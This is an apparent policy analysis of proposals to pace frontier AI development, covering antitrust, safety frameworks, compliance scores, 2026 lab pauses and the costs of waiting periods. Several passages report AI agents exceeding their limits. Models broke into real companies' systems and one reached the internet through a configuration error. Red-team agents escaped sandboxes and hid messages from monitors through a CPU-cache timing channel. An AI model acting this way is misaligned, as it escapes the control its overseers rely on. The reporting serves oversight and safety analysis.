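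Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Official guidance supports him on technical warnings, since the two federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. But that guidance does not settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases, as an industry-wide slowdown would require. The agencies withdrew their more general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* found in July 2026 that no replacement had appeared.

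### The cost of a delay

If AI leads to cures, a slowdown could also delay them, and some people would die who would otherwise have lived. Amodei himself makes this argument. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, stressed prosperity instead. In an interview excerpt that CBS News released on 18 September, he said that America should develop AI "as fast as we can", according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'*.

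One way to weigh a delay is to compare the deaths it causes with the deaths it prevents on average:

smallest worthwhile reduction in risk = lives lost through delay ÷ lives lost in a disaster

Suppose that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year and that advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths (an invented share). A year's delay would then mean 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by at least about 0.4 percentage points (30 million ÷ 8 billion).

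| Length of delay | Reduction needed if a disaster kills everyone | Reduction needed if it kills 1% of people |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.04 points | 4 points |
| One year | 0.4 points | 38 points |
| Two years | 0.75 points | 75 points |

A small reduction in risk can therefore justify a long delay only if the disaster it helps prevent is extinction. If an extra year of safety work cut the risk of disaster from Amodei's estimate of 25% to 24%, and the disaster would kill everyone, the delay would save more than twice as many lives as were lost because of it.

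The table leaves out future generations, whose lives would strengthen the case for delay, and economic growth, which would weaken it. It also assumes that a year's delay at the frontier puts off every cure by a year. But doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and clinical trials would still take time.

The reduction in risk is the hardest number to estimate, and it could be zero or negative if a less careful developer took the lead. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang told CBS there was a 0% chance of AI ending the world by 2030. If he is right, there is no risk of extinction from AI before then for a delay to reduce. His estimate does not cover later years or smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals.

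### Leaving the decision to each company

Others accept that a company should hold back a dangerous model but see no need for an agreed pace. When Amodei called for pacing, Sacks replied "go ahead" on 13 September. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic set the frontier and so could slow it themselves, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*. Demanding their preferred regulation first, he said, would look like blackmail. He added that they already had commercial reasons for caution, since customers punish unreliable models and a damaging cyberattack could bring enormous liability.

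Zuckerberg made the same case two days later. He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and had not asked anyone else to wait. Huang also wants companies to restrain themselves. He says in Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’* that a company that feels it is losing control should pause, fix the problem and continue, and that "we don't need any new laws".

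Unilateral commitments avoid the antitrust problem because they involve no agreement between competitors. Meta acted unilaterally with Muse, as did Anthropic with Mythos.

Withholding a product does not prevent harm that happens before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and on 18 September Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during another test. Google said the model stopped when it identified the systems as real. Customers could not have prevented either incident by refusing to buy the models.

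Liability also has limits. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages beyond that adds little to its caution. Zuckerberg does address development before release with Meta's commitment to use most of its computing power to serve people rather than to race towards recursive self-improvement, but a large company could still do a great deal of research with the rest.

Self-restraint also leaves a company exposed to its rivals, including Chinese ones. Anthropic partly took up Sacks's challenge when it delayed its next pretraining run without waiting for an agreement. But in his November essay, Amodei also asked Congress to impose a 60-to-90-day waiting period on every frontier developer.

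## Whether companies have kept and copied safety commitments

The race to the top depends on companies keeping their safety commitments and on rivals copying them. Both are easiest to check with safety frameworks, because each framework has a date and a published text.

### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI published their first versions that month, though xAI's was a draft.

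This is the order one would expect if rivals were copying Anthropic, but governments were also pressing companies to adopt such policies. In the autumn of 2023, before its summit at Bletchley Park, Britain asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies, including how their safeguards would grow with capability. OpenAI said in October that it was preparing such a policy, only a month after Anthropic announced its own, so OpenAI may have started work before that announcement. The companies also had people and advisers in common. Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic came from OpenAI, and ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, helped Anthropic with its policy and publicly promoted the idea.

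Meta had little sympathy with Anthropic's worries, so it is unlikely to have copied a safety framework out of conviction. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, were the strongest opponents of existential-risk concerns among the major companies. Meta published a framework only when the Seoul deadline arrived.

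Seven of the nine companies in the index signed the Seoul commitments, but only five of them had published a safety framework by June 2026. Mistral, a French company, and Z.ai, a Chinese one, still had not, sixteen months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had neither signed nor published a framework. Nobody could penalise a company for missing the deadline. The five companies with frameworks have since produced fuller versions as compliance deadlines approached in America and Europe, so laws have probably added pressure.

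Anthropic's example and government pressure may have worked together. Governments could ask for safety frameworks more easily once Anthropic had shown what one looked like, and companies that would have ignored Anthropic found it harder to ignore governments. That would still be a kind of race to the top, but it would need a government to bring in the reluctant companies.

The resulting frameworks differ considerably in what they require. The index's reviewers judged Anthropic's the most detailed. They criticised xAI's because it does not tie crossing a threshold to a decision about release, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisers, and the reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement.

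Exceptions for careless rivals spread as well. Anthropic seems to have been first, with a footnote about less careful competitors in October 2024. DeepMind and OpenAI made their own requirements depend on rivals in February and April 2025. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, after about 29 months, and one reviewer blamed this retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". The dates support that only in part, because DeepMind and OpenAI made their changes long before the retreat, though after Anthropic's footnote.

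### Scoring the White House commitments

The most careful study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers an older set of promises, the eight that companies made to the White House from July 2023 onwards. It scored all 16 companies that had signed by 2024 on 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find flaws or had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

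Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. They would have agreed about half the time by chance, though, if both had awarded points at about the rate seen in the final results. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with four.

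| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

Companies did best on commitments that helped them commercially or required little of them. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps them sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with the American institute. Eight companies scored nothing on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

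Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and even the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) got only two of the three points. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the scores they report for individual companies fit the lower figure. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and does not show that the company broke its word. Some of the companies hardly train models of their own, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public.

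The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for steps toward a commitment and subtracted nothing for conduct that worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

The study also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%, but the researchers suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The same doubt applies to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety. Its six members averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The forum may have helped its members comply, or companies already doing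 this work may have been more likely to join. Separating these explanations would require knowing what each company did before it signed.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's index grades how responsibly companies behave by an absolute standard, regardless of what they have promised. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, and seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies on it. Five companies also answered a questionnaire. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began.

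| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Grade for safety framework | Change since winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | Same |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Down |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Same |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | Up |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | Down |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | Same |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | Down |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | Down |
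| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | New to the index |

Of the eight companies with an earlier grade, only Meta's grade rose, while four fell and three stayed the same. Amodei's argument predicts rising grades, because the companies at the bottom should be catching up if good practice is spreading steadily. The comparison is rough because the new edition added indicators on military use and safety incidents, either of which could lower a company's grade even if its behaviour had not changed.

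The institute also campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's statement calling for one. Another is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much these two affected the grades. Still, the four companies in both studies rank in nearly the same order. OpenAI and Anthropic swap first and second place, while Google is third and Meta fourth in both.

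Independently of its grades, the index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed a joint slowdown, but the Future of Life Institute observed that neither had offered to slow down first.

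### Late reports and costly promises

Companies have broken smaller promises too, usually by being late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. Both positions are arguable because the commitments include public transparency but set no deadline for a report on a particular model. xAI more clearly broke its promise to finish its draft framework within three months. It took about six, and in the meantime it released Grok 4 without a safety report.

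OpenAI's best-known failure to keep a commitment involved its July 2023 promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligence. The team broke up less than a year later, and people familiar with its work told reporters that it had never received anything close to that share. Outsiders could not have learned this from OpenAI's publications, because the company did not report how it divided computing power among its teams.

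Companies have kept some promises even when doing so was inconvenient. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological weapon, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards its policy required in such a case. Two months later OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having "high" biological capability under its own framework. Both companies acted before they had proof of danger. Both still released their products, so they gave up only some convenience for users and some engineering time.

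Companies were worse at keeping their promises about military work. From 2024 to 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. Anthropic kept narrower limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost its Pentagon contract for holding to them.

### OpenAI's August pause

The index's evidence cutoff was in June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face. In the following three months, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else, although neither had promised to do so in those terms.

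Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected work piece by piece and let some of it resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI said it paused because of the break-in and early signs that Astra might have "critical" cyber capability. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and to monitor more of what its models did.

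OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It wanted to see how models behaved in smaller runs first, but it did not name any result that would have kept the large run from starting. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on OpenAI's products continued, so customers would have noticed little of this.

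The pause led to a written rule. If monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI's safety, security and research teams receive an alert, and they are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Unlike the pause, the monitoring is ongoing, and OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

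### OpenAI's September pause

The first known test of the rule came on 20 September, a month after OpenAI published it, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. An automatic system should then have shut the run down, but it failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. That was five times as long as staff were allowed to rule out a false alarm.

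The rule concerns the suspicious activity itself, but OpenAI then went much further and halted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models generally. The pause lasted 11 days, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the research systems. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. Agents on separate virtual machines also exchanged messages through a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. One agent changed what the cache held, and another read the message by timing how long the data took to load. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It made the fairly modest claim that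 it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

OpenAI alone decided to resume training. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the two groups said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

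### Rules and reactions

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra applied to a release, not a training run. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November OpenAI was still citing Astra as a model it had held back because meeting the company's safety standards required more time.

Anthropic had its own reason to pause some of its work. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

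| Hold | What prompted it | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face break-in and signs of "critical" cyber capability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | The same | One reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | A model that reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
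| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Public release | Still on hold in mid-November |
| Anthropic, summer | Probably the break-ins during its own tests | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |

Of OpenAI's restrictions, only the August halt to insufficiently protected work on Astra was clearly required by a rule the company had written before the summer, in its Preparedness Framework. The broader pauses came after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the framework. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI introduced safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use) only after the July break-in, and it has not said which requirement the model failed.

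Companies that had weakened their pledges to pause did pause, so the text of a framework is a poor guide to what a company will do. But, as with Mythos, outsiders could not have used the frameworks to predict these pauses or to say when they should end. A company that pauses because of an incident can resume when it believes it has fixed the fault, but one that pauses because a model has crossed a threshold has to show that its safeguards are adequate for a more dangerous model, which may take much longer.

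There is little sign that rivals slowed down in response to OpenAI's pauses. They hardly had the chance in August, because OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it ended. The September pause became public within days, but Anthropic released new models on 22 and 28 September, while OpenAI's training was stopped. Those models must have finished most of their training earlier, so the releases do not show what Anthropic was training at the time. Meta had also delayed a model, but Zuckerberg presented the delay as Meta's own decision. Altman's pledge to admit embedded evaluators, by contrast, came on the same day as Amodei's and did not require OpenAI to stop anything.

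Rivals could not easily have timed a response to OpenAI's restart of training either. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, 22 days after training resumed. A competitor that had agreed to hold back for as long as OpenAI did would have waited about three weeks too long.

The closest thing to a shared response was restricting models' internet access. OpenAI now trains its frontier models on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, citing TechCrunch, says that Anthropic had begun to limit its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI announced this. Anthropic appears to have gone first, but OpenAI had already barred internet access when it resumed training on 1 October. Both companies had recently seen their models break into other people's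 systems, and either could have decided on the restriction independently.

OpenAI will keep its restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not said what improvements would be enough, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would bring heavy overheads, so a rival that trains with live access may gain an advantage.

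## How a staged slowdown would work and what it would cost

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work in 2026 without waiting for the other. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI increasingly makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Under a staged slowdown, developers would instead accept a series of limits, each with a way to check compliance and a condition for moving past it.

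### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The letter says that society might need more time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the technical and governance tools to slow frontier development as a whole. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

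The open letter from frontier lab employees does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it calls for neither a stop nor a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praised this choice because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or that the time to act had come. thezvi counted 1,224 names a day after publication. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, both signed.

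Both companies responded favourably, but OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Altman sounded more open to pacing after the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios quotes him as saying that developers may have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" around its new abilities.

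A developer loses nothing by asking for tools until somebody uses them, so the signatures are better evidence of what staff expect to happen than of what their employers would give up. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Amodei proposed a design in September.

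### Amodei's three steps

Amodei says that his three steps can overlap, and he expects some to be much harder than others.

| | Embedded evaluators | Coordination among democracies | Global coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | Each developer, separately | Frontier developers in democratic countries, with government support where the law is difficult | Democratic and authoritarian governments, above all America's and China's |
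| What it limits | Nothing directly | The rate of "unchecked" AI progress | At first, help with biological weapons and the release of untested models; later perhaps the speed of recursive self-improvement |
| Who would check | The evaluators themselves | Mainly the embedded evaluators | Nobody yet |
| What existed by early December 2026 | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | A voluntary accord on safety standards, but no agreed limit on pace | An American–Chinese hotline for AI incidents |

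Embedded evaluators do not slow development by themselves, but later promises depend on them. For example, an evaluator checking a waiting period would need a log of every computing job that used the new model and what each job was for. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's November essay does not say anyone will keep or publish such a log.

Coordination among democracies has produced few restrictions. The companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to establish standards and best practices, and Amodei sees the accord as support for embedded evaluators across the industry. The accord does not set a pace for AI development, and antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree on one privately.

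An older idea is for one developer to help another instead of competing with it, which would not require a common speed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Two companies that merged their efforts in this way would have no reason to race each other. But OpenAI would have to decide that a rival was both close to success and careful enough, and it has an obvious interest in deciding otherwise.

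Amodei would begin the global step with narrow agreements. According to The Indian Express, he suggests banning AI assistance for biological weapons and requiring tests of powerful models before release. A mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement could come later.

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use their September talks to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. They agreed to set up the incident hotline that month. A hotline lets one government warn another about an accident but does not stop either from training a model. But it could make later agreements easier, since a government that learns about real accidents has more reason to fear the next one. Political conditions were poor, though. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping dismissed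 the essay as a "Cold War playbook".

### Capabilities, computing power or safety cases

Any limit on the pace of AI development requires something to measure. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers the idea of pacing to a pause.

The oldest design uses capability thresholds. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a rule that if a model has capability X, the developer must delay deployment or development until safeguards Y are in place. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the rule.

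A threshold of this kind slows a developer only if a model reaches it before the safeguards are ready. It doesn't otherwise limit the speed of development. The safety frameworks already work roughly this way, and Anthropic's experience with biological tests showed how hard it can be to tell whether a model has reached a threshold.

A limit on computing power avoids that uncertainty, and regulators could raise it in stages, but AI could still advance through better methods. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, an older talk, attributes about half of AI progress over the preceding five years to software, meaning everything except computing power. On that estimate, freezing computing power would at first halve the pace of progress. The talk also suggests that software progress could speed up tenfold once AI can fully automate the research, which would bring overall progress to five times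 the old pace even under the freeze. A shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent such a jump, but the talk treats no single bottleneck as decisive.

Developers could also have to present a safety case before they train a model or use it for the first time. They would have to show that going ahead is safe, instead of being free to proceed until a test shows that it is dangerous. A safety case written before training has to rely on a forecast because the model does not exist yet. One written before first use can draw on tests of the finished model, but by then the company has paid for the training and wants to use the result.

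### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

Altman and Brockman's essay combines thresholds with a common measure. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand it. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

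Pachocki had proposed the measure, called perplexity, on 22 November. Altman called his post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next token in text that it did not see during training. For each token, the model assigns a probability to the one that actually comes next. The score that OpenAI tracks is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

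log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the correct token)

N is the number of tokens, and a lower score means better prediction. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* lists what OpenAI observed while its scores fell. The middle column below shows each score as a probability, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI reported |
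|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model began to answer long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | More new abilities expected, but OpenAI does not know which |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in what a model can do. Pachocki admits that nobody could easily have foreseen which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. Anyone who sets a limit at a score of 0.70 therefore has to guess what models can do just above and below it.

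The measure also misses everything that happens after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, scored about the same. A limit placed just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all the development of reasoning models, which came from post-training. Developers also split text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI accepts that other evaluations must supplement perplexity.

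A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, still thought the perplexity score a better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. Better pretraining methods lower the perplexity score, but a limit on computing power would not account for them.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, which is people's ability to follow what a model is doing and why. Developers now monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Pachocki says they might first have to develop a successor to that method, for example. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that monitorability and alignment will limit progress in the immediate term. He leaves it to society to decide how much smarter than people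 AI should become.

The proposal gives no initial figure, names no body to verify compliance and sets no penalty. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's scores because the company calculates them with internal code. The article says the proposal differs from Amodei's plan mainly in who decides. OpenAI relies on an agreement among developers, whereas Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed evaluators could block a model. Amodei welcomed the perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure, so the two companies may be closer on what to measure than on who should enforce limits.

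OpenAI acted unilaterally by publishing its scores, and Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer view of where the company stands. In some models of a technology race, close competitors take more risks when they know where their rivals stand.

### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

On the same day, Anthropic took measures that apply at different stages of a model's development and release. It adopted the 14-day waiting period for capability research, delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times reports that it also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

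Amodei called the waiting period an experiment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and said Anthropic may lengthen it. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which is longer than Anthropic's own period. The two rules also seem to differ in scope. Diario TI describes the legal version as covering a model much more capable than its predecessor, so Anthropic's rule could apply more often.

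Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay, and that it had helped the company move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Eadicicco reports that Anthropic is also setting up new computing systems to protect its model weights. The number of fixes is evidence that people did the work, but it is a poor measure of how much safer the company became, because Anthropic did not say how serious the issues were.

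The hold on releases is instead meant to protect the public from customers who would misuse the models. Tech Trenches describes it as covering some newer models until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers. The company can still use those models in its own research, so the hold does little to slow recursive self-improvement.

### Whether the delay was a sacrifice

Critics have suggested that Anthropic presented an existing decision as a new act of restraint. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, the company said it had "recently" chosen to delay a pretraining run for more than a month to better protect its weights from theft. That passage appeared among the risks to investors, alongside a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the same delay as evidence of leadership once the shares were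 on sale.

The filing shows that Anthropic had already decided on the delay before 30 November, but not that its motive was commercial. A company has to warn investors about a costly decision whatever the reason, and Anthropic gave the same main reason both times. Nobody outside the company has seen the original timetable, so a skeptic can still suspect that pretraining would have been delayed anyway. An embedded evaluator with access to dated planning documents could establish whether Anthropic moved the run from November, but not what it would have done if it had not been planning a stock market listing.

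Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of whether investors thought the delay would cost the company much. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. But MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy.

### What a waiting period would cost

A waiting period delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 60 days. The new model makes research 2.0 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the previous one makes it 1.8 times as fast.

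Without a waiting period, each cycle produces as much research as 120 days of unaided work (60 × 2.0). With a 14-day wait, researchers use the previous model for 14 days and the new one for 46:

14 × 1.8 + 46 × 2.0 = 117.2

The developer loses 2.8 of its 120 days of research, or about 2.3%. With a 60-day wait, it uses the previous model for the whole cycle and gets 108 days of research, a loss of 10%. A 90-day wait extends into the next cycle, so researchers spend half their time with a model two generations old. If that model makes research 1.6 times as fast, the loss is 15%.

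The result is very different if all capability research stops during the wait. A 14-day stop lengthens each 60-day cycle to 74 days, so the pace falls to 60/74, or about 81%, of what it was.

| Length of wait | Loss if researchers use older models | Loss if research stops |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3% | 19% |
| 60 days | 10% | 50% |
| 90 days | 15% | 60% |

Anthropic announced the version with the smaller slowdown. It would lose 2.3% of each 60-day cycle, or less than a day and a half, so the rule would not slow each model by two weeks. Even Amodei's proposed law would cause much less delay than its 60 to 90 days suggest, as long as each model improves only a little on the last.

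That condition matters a great deal. For any wait no longer than a cycle:

share of research lost = (wait ÷ cycle) × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

If the new model makes research 3.0 times as fast and the old one only 2.0 times, a 14-day wait reduces research progress by about 8% and a 60-day wait by 33%. The rule therefore delays research more when a new model is a sudden leap than when progress is gradual. A sudden leap gives a developer the most reason to be careful, but it is also when the developer will most want an exception.

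These averages leave out one possible benefit of a short wait. According to The Straits Times, Amodei thinks even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. If the model has a hidden fault, its developer has 14 days to find it before that work begins, which is not long. A fault that appears on average once in 30 days of use has about a 37% chance of appearing at least once in 14 days, 86% in 60 and 95% in 90.

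### What a delay does to a lead

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months (about 91 days), a six-week delay would use 46% of its lead, and a second would leave it about a week ahead. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September would have used 12% of a three-month lead.

These are upper estimates, because a company that delays one pretraining run can still improve its existing models with reinforcement learning and develop better methods for the run that starts in January. A rival gains the full six weeks only if all of Anthropic's progress has to wait for that run.

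A shared slowdown would spare each American developer this loss, since its domestic rivals would slow down too. The American developers' lead over China, which Amodei puts at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, would still shrink. If they are six months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese developers keep theirs, the two sides will be level after a year. The Americans will have taken that year to make six months' worth of progress, which gives them six extra months for safety work. If they slow by only a quarter, the lead lasts two years, but they still gain only six months.

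The leading developers cannot gain more time than their lead without being overtaken, however gradually they slow down. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is one to four times the American lead over China. Coordination among democracies could therefore provide only part of the time he wants. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from export controls that widen the lead. This calculation assumes that Chinese developers advance independently. To the extent that they copy American models, they would slow down too, and the leading developers could delay longer without being overtaken.

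The Indian Express reports that Amodei thinks American companies should not slow down on their own while Chinese ones remain free to advance. Anthropic's six-week delay appears to conflict with this view, but it uses up between 11% and 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months, a loss he evidently thinks is acceptable for the country. A unilateral delay of a year would use up the whole lead.

### What the time would buy

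Amodei wants to use the extra time to run AI companies more reliably and to work on alignment, interpretability, and testing. He also thinks the public needs time to deliberate about how people use the technology. How much an extra month helps depends on what limits each kind of work.

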